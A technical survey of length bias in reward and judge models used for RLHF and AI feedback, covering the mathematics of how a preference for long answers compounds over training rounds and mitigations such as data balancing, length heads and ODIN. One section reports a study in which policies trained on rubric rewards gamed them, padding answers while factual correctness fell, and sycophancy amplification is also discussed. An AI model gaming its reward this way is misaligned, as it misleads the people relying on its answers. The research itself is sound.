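# Separating length from quality in reward and judge models used for AI feedback

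## How a preference for long answers enters training and builds up over rounds

A large language model first learns to continue text, and further training then shapes how it answers requests. Much of this later training uses comparisons. Two answers to the same prompt form a preference pair, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark the answers. Human marking is slow and expensive, so developers often use another model instead, which is usually called AI feedback.

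Either a reward model or a judge model can do the labelling. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how helpful the answer is. A judge model is a language model instructed to score or compare answers in words, sometimes against a written list of criteria (a rubric). Either kind is called a feedback model when its judgments are used to train another model, called the policy. For each prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over possible answers.

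Feedback models tend to score long answers higher than short ones. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, call this length bias when the longer answer scores higher without being more informative. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists it with similar biases toward paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. Singhal and colleagues documented length bias in 2024, and it has persisted despite later countermeasures. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 between score and length for two 8-billion-parameter reward models that had already been trained to reduce the bias.

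### One round of training

A round is one full cycle of writing, labelling and training:

1. The current policy writes two or more answers to each prompt.
2. The feedback model scores the answers or picks a winner.
3. The verdicts become a training signal. Depending on the method, they train a new reward model, serve directly as rewards, or form preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage.
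4. Training shifts the policy toward answers with higher reward, and the new policy writes the answers for the next round.

Most reward models get their scores from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Training adjusts $r$ to minimise the loss

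$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the preference pairs. The loss is small when chosen answers outscore rejected ones and large when the order is reversed.

This formula has no term for length, which enters through the labels. If a labeller facing two equally good answers picks the longer one 55% of the time, the loss is lowest when the longer answer scores higher by $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general version. If the Bradley-Terry model can fit the labellers' preferences exactly, the average score gap between two groups of answers equals the average log-odds with which labellers prefer one group to the other. Because the average is taken over log-odds, a few pairs with very lopsided preferences can outweigh many with mild ones, so how often the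 longer answer wins doesn't determine whether longer answers score higher on average.

The policy then trains on the scores, under a restraint. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is a fixed model and usually the one that training started from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the distance: it is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the log of how much more probable each answer has become. A large $\beta$ holds the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets the reward pull it further. This objective has an exact solution:

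$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies, because the gaps between their rewards differ in size.

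### The covariance rule

The solution gives the change in answer length directly. Fix one prompt and let $L$ be the length of an answer in tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. The mean length under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[L\,e^{r/\beta}]\,/\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Subtract the old mean and the difference takes the form of a covariance:

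$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[L] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[L] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(L,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

So far this is exact. When the rewards are small compared with $\beta$, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The constant 1 drops out of the covariance, the denominator is close to 1, and what remains is

$$\Delta \text{(mean length)} \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(L, r)}{\beta}$$

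Mean length rises when, among the answers the reference policy would write to that prompt, longer ones score higher.

Shapira and colleagues state both the exact identity and the first-order rule as conditions for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the $\beta$ above.) They did not study length, but their theorem covers any bounded property of an answer, so it can be applied to length under a token limit. They tested the direction of the effect for sycophancy. For prompts containing a false belief, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers with public reward models, and the agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then sampled $N$ answers to each prompt from a separate policy and kept the highest-scoring one. Sycophancy rose with $N$ on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher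 and fell on the others.

The approximation is known to be unreliable under strong optimisation. The exponential then gives most of its weight to the few highest-scoring answers, so a handful of outliers can reverse the direction predicted from the average. The formulas also assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approaches.

### From one round to ten

Suppose a prompt has three equally likely answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, with rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and $\beta = 1$. The preference for longer answers is weak, since under Bradley-Terry the longest answer beats the shortest 55% of the time, as with the labeller above.

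The lengths deviate from their mean by −100, 0 and 100, the rewards by −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The products are 10, 0 and 10, with an average of 6.67, so the rule predicts a mean of about 206.7 tokens after one round. The exact formula agrees to that decimal. If the resulting policy now becomes the reference for the next round, and the rewards stay as they were, the policy develops like this:

| Rounds | P(100 tokens) | P(200 tokens) | P(300 tokens) | Mean length |
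|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 200.0 |
| 1 | 30% | 33% | 37% | 206.7 |
| 2 | 27% | 33% | 40% | 213.2 |
| 5 | 19% | 31% | 51% | 232.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 257.5 |

(Adding the first-order step twice would give 213.3 after two rounds.) The factors $e^{r/\beta}$ simply multiply from round to round, so the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

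When the reference model is updated each round, the KL penalty limits the policy's change in each round, but not its total change. Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ are then the same as a single round at $\beta = 0.1$.

Growth slows as the long answer becomes more likely, because the spread of lengths narrows and the covariance shrinks. Ten steps of 6.67 tokens would otherwise have reached 266.7, and an eleventh round would add about four tokens. Rescaling the rewards can weaken this slowdown. Lamparth and colleagues note that a standard stabilising step in RLHF divides the rewards by their spread in each batch, which enlarges the differences just as they become small. The ceiling of 300 tokens also exists only in this example. A real policy gives some probability to much longer answers, so its answers can keep getting longer for as long as the scores keep rising.

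Now suppose that every round restarts from the original model instead. With the same rewards, each round solves the same problem, so the mean stays at 206.7 however many rounds there are. Restarting no longer guarantees this if the rewards change.

Schemes that use only the ranking of answers respond more abruptly to a length preference. If two answers are drawn from the starting policy and the one with the higher reward is kept, five of the nine equally likely draws leave the 300-token answer, three leave the 200-token answer and one leaves the 100-token answer, so the kept answers average 244 tokens. Rewards of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 would give the same result. A length preference too weak to matter under a KL penalty can therefore have a large effect when the feedback model is used only to choose the better answer.

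### Why length is a hard case

Length is hard to remove from the scores because it is related to quality. A longer answer may contain more information, such as an extra step in a proof or the exception to a medical rule. Kim and colleagues describe natural answers as lying on a thin surface in a space of content and length. Moving along that surface to a longer answer usually changes the content too, so ordinary preference pairs cannot show which of the two the labeller responded to. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as the standard example of a partly informative feature. It contributes to quality through comprehensiveness, but it is also associated with other traits such as hedging and sycophancy.

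A simple model makes the difficulty concrete. Write the reward as $r = q + bL$, where $q$ is the feedback model's estimate of quality and $b$ is a bonus per token that no content justifies. Then, for one prompt,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L, r) = \mathrm{Cov}(L, q) + b\,\mathrm{Var}(L)$$

The first term can be legitimate, but the second is length bias. In the three-answer example, the rewards are consistent with either $b = 0.001$ and three equally good answers, or $b = 0$ and each extra hundred tokens adding real substance. The policy drifts identically in both cases.

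A mitigation can therefore fail in two ways. If it sets $b$ to zero but $q$ still overrates longer answers for some other reason, the drift continues. If it forces the whole covariance to zero when longer answers really are better, it has to make $b$ negative, and the policy then trains on a penalty for useful detail. Removing the correlation with length is different from removing length bias, and an observed correlation does not show which of these a method has done.

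### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The pooled correlation with length covers answers to all prompts together, while the within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt. The two can have opposite signs.

Suppose one prompt asks for a name and another for an essay:

| Prompt | Answer length | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 50 | 0.2 |
| Name | 100 | 0.1 |
| Essay | 500 | 1.2 |
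| Essay | 550 | 1.1 |

The shorter answer scores higher on each prompt, even though the pooled correlation of +0.98 looks like an extreme length bias. With equally likely answers and $\beta = 1$, a round of training shortens the mean answer by about 1.2 tokens on both prompts. If the name answers instead score 1.1 and 1.2 and the essay answers 0.1 and 0.2, the pooled correlation becomes −0.98, but training lengthens the mean answer on both prompts.

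Only a preference for length among answers to the same prompt changes the policy, because training can only shift probability among the answers to a given prompt. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, since $Z(x)$ cancels it. The Bradley-Terry loss also leaves that constant undetermined, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues show that a pooled measure of a reward's reliance on length mixes the within-prompt part with differences between prompts. They think this matters for length in particular, since harder prompts draw longer answers.

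Published figures often don't state whether they are pooled across prompts or measured within them. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic dataset for preference training, gives a pooled correlation of 0.31 between length and reward over 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. Within prompts, the longest candidate won 30.8% of the time and chosen answers were 7.5% longer than rejected ones. The paper concludes from these within-prompt figures that length is not the dominant factor, which seems right. But the longest of five would win only about 20% of the time if length played no part, and under the covariance rule, a small positive covariance is enough for a length preference to build up over enough rounds.

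A within-prompt correlation between length and score can also mislead if it is read as proof of bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six judge configurations grade six sets of model-written answers to 24 open-ended examination questions, using a rubric that included the official answer where one existed. For every judge, the median correlation between length and score within a question was between +0.60 and +0.74. Across writers, however, longer answers did not score higher. Three of the answer sets averaged about 230 characters per answer and the other three about 520, yet their mean marks were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Lin's explanation is that within a question, the answer covering more of the rubric is both longer and better. In the terms used above, $b$ is near zero and $\mathrm{Cov}(L, q)$ is not. The study is small, and no human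 marker checked the grades, but comparing scores across writers is a good way to distinguish a bias toward length from a correlation between length and quality.

### Training on completeness

Lin did not train a policy on those scores. If a policy's own samples showed the same within-question pattern, training would lengthen its answers whether or not the scores were biased. Whether the longer answers were better would depend on how well the rubric's definition of completeness matched what readers want.

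Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on this kind of feedback, using a judge model's rubric scores as the reward. Their algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers sampled for the same prompt. Mean answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics contained no bonus for length, but about 90% of their weight went to items asking whether some content was present. Among answers to the same prompt, the total rubric score correlated with length at +0.51. For the items that checked for the presence of something the figure was +0.53, and for those that checked for the absence of errors or unwanted content it was about zero. (The answers came from successive stages of training, which raised length and score together, so this is not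 quite the covariance in the rule.)

Three frontier models then rated the answers on a seven-point scale without the rubric. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. These raters are also models and may have their own biases, though here they gave the longer answers lower overall scores. The most likely explanation is that $q$ was flawed because it counted content that was present and gave little weight to content that was wrong or unwanted.

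Feedback from a judge model doesn't have to make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a study of health conversations, rubric-based rewards reduced the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, and rewards from human-written rubrics reduced it to 425. The sign of the covariance between reward and length depends on what the rubric rewards and what the starting policy tends to write, and a wordy starting model has room to shorten its answers. *Health-SCORE* cautions that shorter answers do not rule out other shortcuts.

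A length-debiased feedback model is one whose $b$ is close to zero on the answers its developers tested, which may differ from the answers a trained policy later writes. Suppose such a model labels one round of data, the policy trains on the labels and writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats ten times. Does answer length settle at the length the content justifies, or does it keep drifting?

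## Balancing the preference data by length

A developer can start reducing length bias in a feedback model by changing its training data. If longer answers win too often in that data, the simplest fix is to discard some of the pairs they won. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried this on three preference datasets in *A Long Way to Go*, after measuring how much of the benefit of reward training came from length.

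In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. Stack ranks technical answers from StackExchange by their upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one from a prompt asking for a helpful answer and one from a prompt asking for an unhelpful one, so the labels are a form of AI feedback. For each dataset, the team trained a reward model and then trained a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both were 7-billion-parameter Llama models. PPO increased the mean answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

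### A reward that only measures length

To isolate the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards only within each bucket. Improvement within a bucket cannot come from longer answers. It made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers started near the token limit and had little room to grow. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because training lengthened answers so much that few buckets held answers from both before and after. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. Length still accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

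They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest at a target length $L$, somewhat above the starting model's average, and falls for shorter or longer answers. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting model's, as judged by prompted OpenAI models in place of humans. Mean answer length in tokens is in brackets.

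| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. The team warns that the judges may simply like long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than training on the length formula, yet won only about half the time, so the training must have changed something besides length. The team guesses that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

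### Discarding pairs until the counts match

The imbalance in the data looks mild. The longer answer is chosen in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. To remove the imbalance, Singhal and colleagues binned the pairs by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and dropped pairs to make the distribution symmetrical. For example, if the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer in 500 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 400, they would drop 100 of the 500. The correlations below are calculated within each prompt, over eight sampled answers.

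| Dataset | Reward-model accuracy, before and after balancing | Correlation with length, before and after | Policy length: at the start, unbalanced data, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5%, 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 | 100, 230, – |
| Stack | 70%, 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 | 203, 257, 148 |
| RLCD | 80%, 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 | 59, 94, 82 |

Some loss of accuracy is expected because the held-out pairs come from the same datasets, where the longer answer is usually preferred. A reward model that stops using length will therefore agree with fewer labels, even if it judges content as well as before. But on WebGPT, the balanced model seems to have learned little that can replace length, since its 52.6% accuracy is barely better than chance. The team gives no policy result for this model.

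Balancing succeeded on Stack, where the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's and simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation between length and reward, possibly because of how the pairs were generated. An answer written to be helpful probably contains more detail than an unhelpful one of the same length, and a reward model that rewards detail will still score longer answers higher among new samples.

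The paper's explanation is different. The team tracked the score gap for every training pair over several passes through the data. The gap stayed near zero for most pairs, so the reward model learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, both when its prediction was correct and when it was wrong. The model may therefore learn its length preference from a small set of easy pairs, and having equal numbers of pairs won by longer and shorter answers does not give the two groups equal influence on training.

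A lower correlation doesn't guarantee shorter answers from the policy either. The team also tried adding pairs in which the rejected answer to a prompt is labeled better than a good answer to an unrelated prompt. On RLCD this lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43 without reducing accuracy, but the policy's answers were 112 tokens long, compared with 94 without the added pairs. One possible reason, based on the covariance rule, is that the pull on length depends on how widely the rewards are spread, which a correlation ignores.

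### Balance overall and balance within a type of prompt

Even if every pair had the same influence, equal totals could hide opposite preferences. In an invented set of 900 pairs, 660 answer requests for an explanation and 240 answer requests for a fact. Each cell gives the number of pairs where the longer answer won, then the number where the shorter one did.

| Data | Explanations | Facts | Pairs kept |
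|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 540 / 120 | 60 / 180 | 900 |
| Balanced overall | 270 / 120 | 30 / 180 | 600 |
| Balanced within each type | 120 / 120 | 60 / 60 | 360 |

After balancing the dataset as a whole, the longer answer wins 300 pairs and loses 300. But a reward model's scores also depend on the prompt, and among explanations the longer answer still wins 69% of the time. Dropping half of the pairs in which the longer answer was chosen halves the odds in its favour for every type of prompt. Under Bradley-Terry, this lowers the longer answer's score relative to the shorter one's by $\log 2$, about 0.69. The preference for long explanations shrinks from 1.50 to 0.81, while the preference for short factual answers grows from 1.10 to 1.79. A policy trained on these scores would write longer explanations and shorter factual answers, and its overall mean length might hardly change.

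Balancing within each type removes both preferences but discards 60% of the data. It also assumes that longer explanations should win exactly half the time. If they are better more often than that, the balanced labels make the per-token bonus $b$ negative. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes among its limitations that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero, because people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. *One Bias After Another* cites earlier findings that length corrections often overcorrect and hurt later performance. Its own goal is narrower than neutrality, requiring only that length alone not change the score when correctness stays the same.

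The labels can't show how much of a preference for length is justified. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that if nobody has identified an unwanted feature in advance and every labeller responds to it, it is indistinguishable from a true cause of quality. Length is easy to measure, but when their method is given a measured feature, it keeps only the factors that are statistically independent of that feature. Thoroughness is unlikely to be independent of length, so the method would probably discard it.

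Many datasets also have only one pair per prompt, so discarding pairs cannot balance length within a prompt. Balancing it requires either new answers or new prompts for the existing answers.

### Adding length instructions to the prompt

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, kept the answers and changed the prompts. They first tested ordinary reward models by replacing each prompt with an empty one or a random one from elsewhere in the data. The models kept the same preference in over 85% of cases and were about as accurate as before. Length was a likely cue, because the chosen answer was longer in 59.78% of the test pairs. Yet the same models performed at chance at judging which of two answers obeyed a word limit.

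Teaching them word limits in the obvious way, by adding a limit to the prompt and comparing two answers, made things worse. The models quickly learned to check the limit and became less accurate about quality. Cai and colleagues instead hold the answer fixed and compare two prompts, which they call response-conditioned Bradley-Terry training. Each original pair yields two new comparisons:

- The chosen answer $y_w$ should score higher under the original prompt $x$ than under $x^-$, the same prompt with a length limit that $y_w$ breaks.
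- The rejected answer $y_l$ should score higher under $x^+$, the prompt with a limit that $y_l$ meets, than under the original prompt.

If the chosen answer has 120 words, for instance, $x^-$ might add "use 80 words or less". The loss applies the usual formula to both comparisons, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x^-,y_w)\big)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x^+,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

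Both sides of each new comparison use the same answer, so any fixed bonus for its length cancels. To distinguish the two prompts correctly, the model has to relate the answer's length to the limit. Training also includes the original pairs, which are still imbalanced, and the new comparisons don't directly penalise length on ordinary prompts. The hope is that a model trained to represent length explicitly will stop using it as a hidden cue, and the support for this comes from experiments.

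In a fairer test of quality, GPT-4o rewrote every test pair twice, keeping the meaning but making the rejected answer longer in one version and shorter in the other. Across six base models, ordinary reward models scored 54 to 61% on these pairs, and response-conditioned ones scored 70 to 73%. A two-head reward model, which scores length separately from quality, scored 56 to 68%. With PPO, response-conditioned reward models cut the policy's average length by 54% compared with ordinary ones. The win rate against the starting model rose from 38% to 44% with a small reward model and from 40% to 49% with a larger one. All these win rates are below 50%, so they don't by themselves show that training improved on the starting model. The DPO version reached a 64% win rate with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 43% for ordinary DPO, and its answers were 17% shorter.

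The method needs both kinds of comparison. When the team left out either kind, accuracy on quality fell back to between 50 and 59%. With only the broken-limit comparisons, a prompt with a limit is always on the losing side, so the reward model learned a new shortcut of marking down any answer to such a prompt, even one that met the limit.

### Rewriting the answers

Kim and colleagues use a language model (GPT-4o-mini) to rewrite the answers. When a long answer A beat a short answer B, the model produces two kinds of variant. One keeps A's meaning but cuts filler and repetition to match B's length. The other keeps A's length but has worse content, for example with details removed. The model also pads B to A's length. Both kinds of variant are counterfactuals, answers that change either length or content while keeping the other roughly fixed. Length is measured in five bins, from very short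 to very long, and a classifier checks whether the meaning was preserved.

The team first uses the variants to test for length bias. If a reward model prefers A to B but prefers B to A′, shortening A has reversed its preference. The team counts a pair as length-biased when more than half of its variants cause a reversal, and 47% of 49,861 pairs met that criterion. That figure doesn't estimate how common length bias is in general, because the team had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was longer.

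The flipped cases then become training data, with B labeled better than A′ and A labeled better than A″. The team generated about 945,000 variants from 50,000 original pairs and kept 412,286 training pairs.

The weak point is the new label that B beats A′, which comes from a reward model on the assumption that at equal length only content can affect the result. If shortening A removed something useful that the classifier missed, B wins on content and the pair is wrongly counted as biased. This is most likely for dense answers, whose length is justified. The training pairs also match in length, so in the model $r = q + bL$ the term $bL$ nearly cancels from each comparison. Such pairs teach the reward model about content but do little to directly reduce a length bonus it already has. That may be why light fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, had no effect here while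 full fine-tuning did.

When people preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model also scored that answer higher 24.9% of the time. The rate was 49.3% after full fine-tuning and 24.8% after LoRA. Choosing at random would also give about 50%. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, full fine-tuning raised overall accuracy from 48.6% to 50.6% but lowered accuracy on chat questions from 71.8% to 49.1%. We can't tell from these results whether full fine-tuning removed the model's length bias or most of its preferences.

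The policies trained against these reward models are better evidence. Training against the fully fine-tuned reward model gave answers 45% shorter than training against the original. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both sides wrote equally long answers, rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and the raw win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. Shorter answers alone don't explain this, because a policy trained with a two-head reward model wrote answers of similar length and had a length-controlled win rate of only 12.2%. It is unclear how a reward model so close to chance on RewardBench could produce the gain, but it may be more accurate on the policy's own answers than on the benchmark's.

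Despite its bias, the original reward model left average length almost unchanged from supervised training (2,048 against 2,061), while the debiased one nearly halved it. By the covariance rule, a reward uncorrelated with length would leave the mean roughly unchanged, so the debiased model tended to score this policy's shorter answers higher. Either those answers were better or the correction had overshot. The same two explanations are possible for the balanced Stack model, which took its policy from 203 tokens to 148.

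### When the next answers come from a changed policy

Balancing applies only to a particular set of pairs, which the next round of data replaces. A reward model frozen after balancing has been trained only on the lengths and habits of the models that wrote those pairs. If the policy later learns to add caveats, headings or worked examples, it will produce long answers of a kind the balanced data may hardly contain. Kim and colleagues lengthened answers mainly with filler, redundant phrases and repetition, so a reward model trained on their data learns little about judging a policy that pads with plausible detail. PPO runs already test this to some extent, because the policy changes while the reward model stays fixed, and on RLCD the policy's answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens under a balanced reward model. But none of these experiments labeled a new round of preference data after the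 policy had changed.

If each round starts from the previous round's policy, overcorrection builds up just as length bias does. A slight preference for short answers then makes them shorter each round, until shortening them further no longer raises their scores.

The alternative is to balance the data again in every round. The more lopsided the new labels are, the more pairs the developer has to discard. If the feedback model picks the longer answer in 60% of 1,000 pairs, 200 pairs must go, and if it does so in 80%, 600 must go. Balancing also doesn't change which longer answers won, so the remaining pairs can still include padded answers that beat better short ones. And balanced labels keep length roughly where the policy has already taken it, so if the first round made the answers too long, balancing the second won't train the policy to shorten them.

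A developer could keep the counterfactuals closer to the policy by rewriting the policy's current outputs in each round. At the rate in Kim and colleagues' study, every round would require about 19 rewrites per original pair. A reward model would also label each new batch, so any errors it makes in judging content at equal length would recur.

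## A reward model with a separate length head

Balancing the data is meant to stop the reward model from learning a length preference. Another approach lets the model learn the preference in a separate head, which the developer removes before training the policy.

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tried this approach with two models that score the same answers: a main model of 7 billion parameters and a "bias-only" model of 560 million. They are trained together so that the product of their outputs fits the preference pairs. Random noise added to the small model's input obscures the meaning of the words but not the length of the answer. If the small model accounts for the effect of length, training the main model to capture it too improves the fit little. After training, only the main model supplies rewards to the policy.

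This reduced the length bias but did not remove it. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 in reward models built on BLOOMZ, and from 0.28 to 0.22 in those built on LLaMA. One policy's responses averaged 513 tokens before PPO, 689 after PPO with an ordinary reward model, and 586 after PPO with the main model alone. In human evaluation, the policy trained with the main model alone had a 57% win rate against the one trained with the ordinary reward model, counting ties as half a win.

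The training loss doesn't refer to length, so the method depends on the small bias-only model learning length and little else, but it probably learned more. When Shen and colleagues tried bias-only models of four sizes, accuracy on preference pairs rose from 56% for the smallest to 67% for the largest, always within a percentage point of the main model's. Larger models shouldn't be better at counting tokens, so the discarded bias-only model may also have learned to judge quality to some extent.

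### How ODIN splits the score

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put length into the loss explicitly. (The name refers to the Norse god who gave up an eye for wisdom.) An ordinary reward model is a language model that turns a prompt and an answer into a vector of features, $h(x,y)$, followed by a linear layer, or head, that reduces the vector to a score. ODIN has two heads on the same features, one for quality and one for length:

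$$r^Q(x,y) = W_Q\,h(x,y), \qquad r^L(x,y) = W_L\,h(x,y)$$

The usual ranking loss applies to their sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w)+r^L(x,y_w)-r^Q(x,y_l)-r^L(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This alone separates nothing, because moving part of the score from one head to the other leaves the sum unchanged. A second loss therefore assigns the heads their roles:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}}(y) = \big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

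Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation with answer length $L$ over a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head has no correlation with length and the length head has a perfect one.

The length head is useful for training the reward model, even though the policy is trained without its score. Human labellers favour longer answers, so a single head required to be uncorrelated with length would fit their labels poorly. With two heads, the sum of the scores can fit the labels while the quality score stays uncorrelated with length.

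A third loss pushes the two weight vectors toward a right angle, where their dot product is zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

Orthogonal weights don't guarantee uncorrelated scores, because the features may be correlated. But training also changes the features, and Chen and colleagues expect it to separate information about quality and length along the two weight directions.

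Training can minimise both added losses by shrinking $W_Q$ to zero. The quality head then gives every answer the same score, which has no relation to length, and only the length head affects the ranking. Removing the length head would leave the policy with no useful reward. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues apply weight normalisation to both heads, which represents the direction of a weight vector separately from its size.

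The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}}(y_w) + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}}(y_l) + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$$

with $\lambda_L = \lambda_O = 1$ in the main experiments. After training, the developer discards $r^L$ and uses only $r^Q$ for reinforcement learning.

In the model $r = q + bL$, the length head would ideally learn $bL$ and the quality head would learn $q$. But if longer answers really are better, requiring zero correlation between the quality head's output and length forces part of $q$ into the length head too, and the developer discards it along with the bias.

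### Results on OpenAssistant

Chen and colleagues started both the reward model and the policy from Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama 2. Their preference data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. According to the *ODIN* preprint (2024), the training set had 22,065 pairs, with another 7,494 prompts for reinforcement learning. They trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares the reward for a sampled answer with the reward for the answer the policy produces when it always picks the most likely next token.

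The table shows how the reward models did on held-out pairs. In 66% of these, the chosen answer was the longer one.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without orthogonality loss | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

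The correlation almost disappeared, while accuracy fell by less than one point. Two rank correlations that the loss did not target also fell below 0.01. The orthogonality loss seems to add little here, but policies trained with it did better.

Chen and colleagues compared policies by having GPT-4 judge their answers to 300 prompts against Vicuna's, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 itself tends to favour long answers, which would make a single score hard to interpret, so they trained many policies with different settings and plotted each one's score against its mean answer length. The upper edge of such a plot, the Pareto front, shows the best score a method reached at each length. For both PPO and ReMax, ODIN's front was above the ordinary reward model's at every length from 210 tokens up. Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens.

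Runs reach the Pareto front partly by luck, so a method with more runs has an advantage. The ordinary reward model should have had that advantage, since its front came from a larger search that included length penalties and caps on extreme rewards, and this makes ODIN's lead more convincing.

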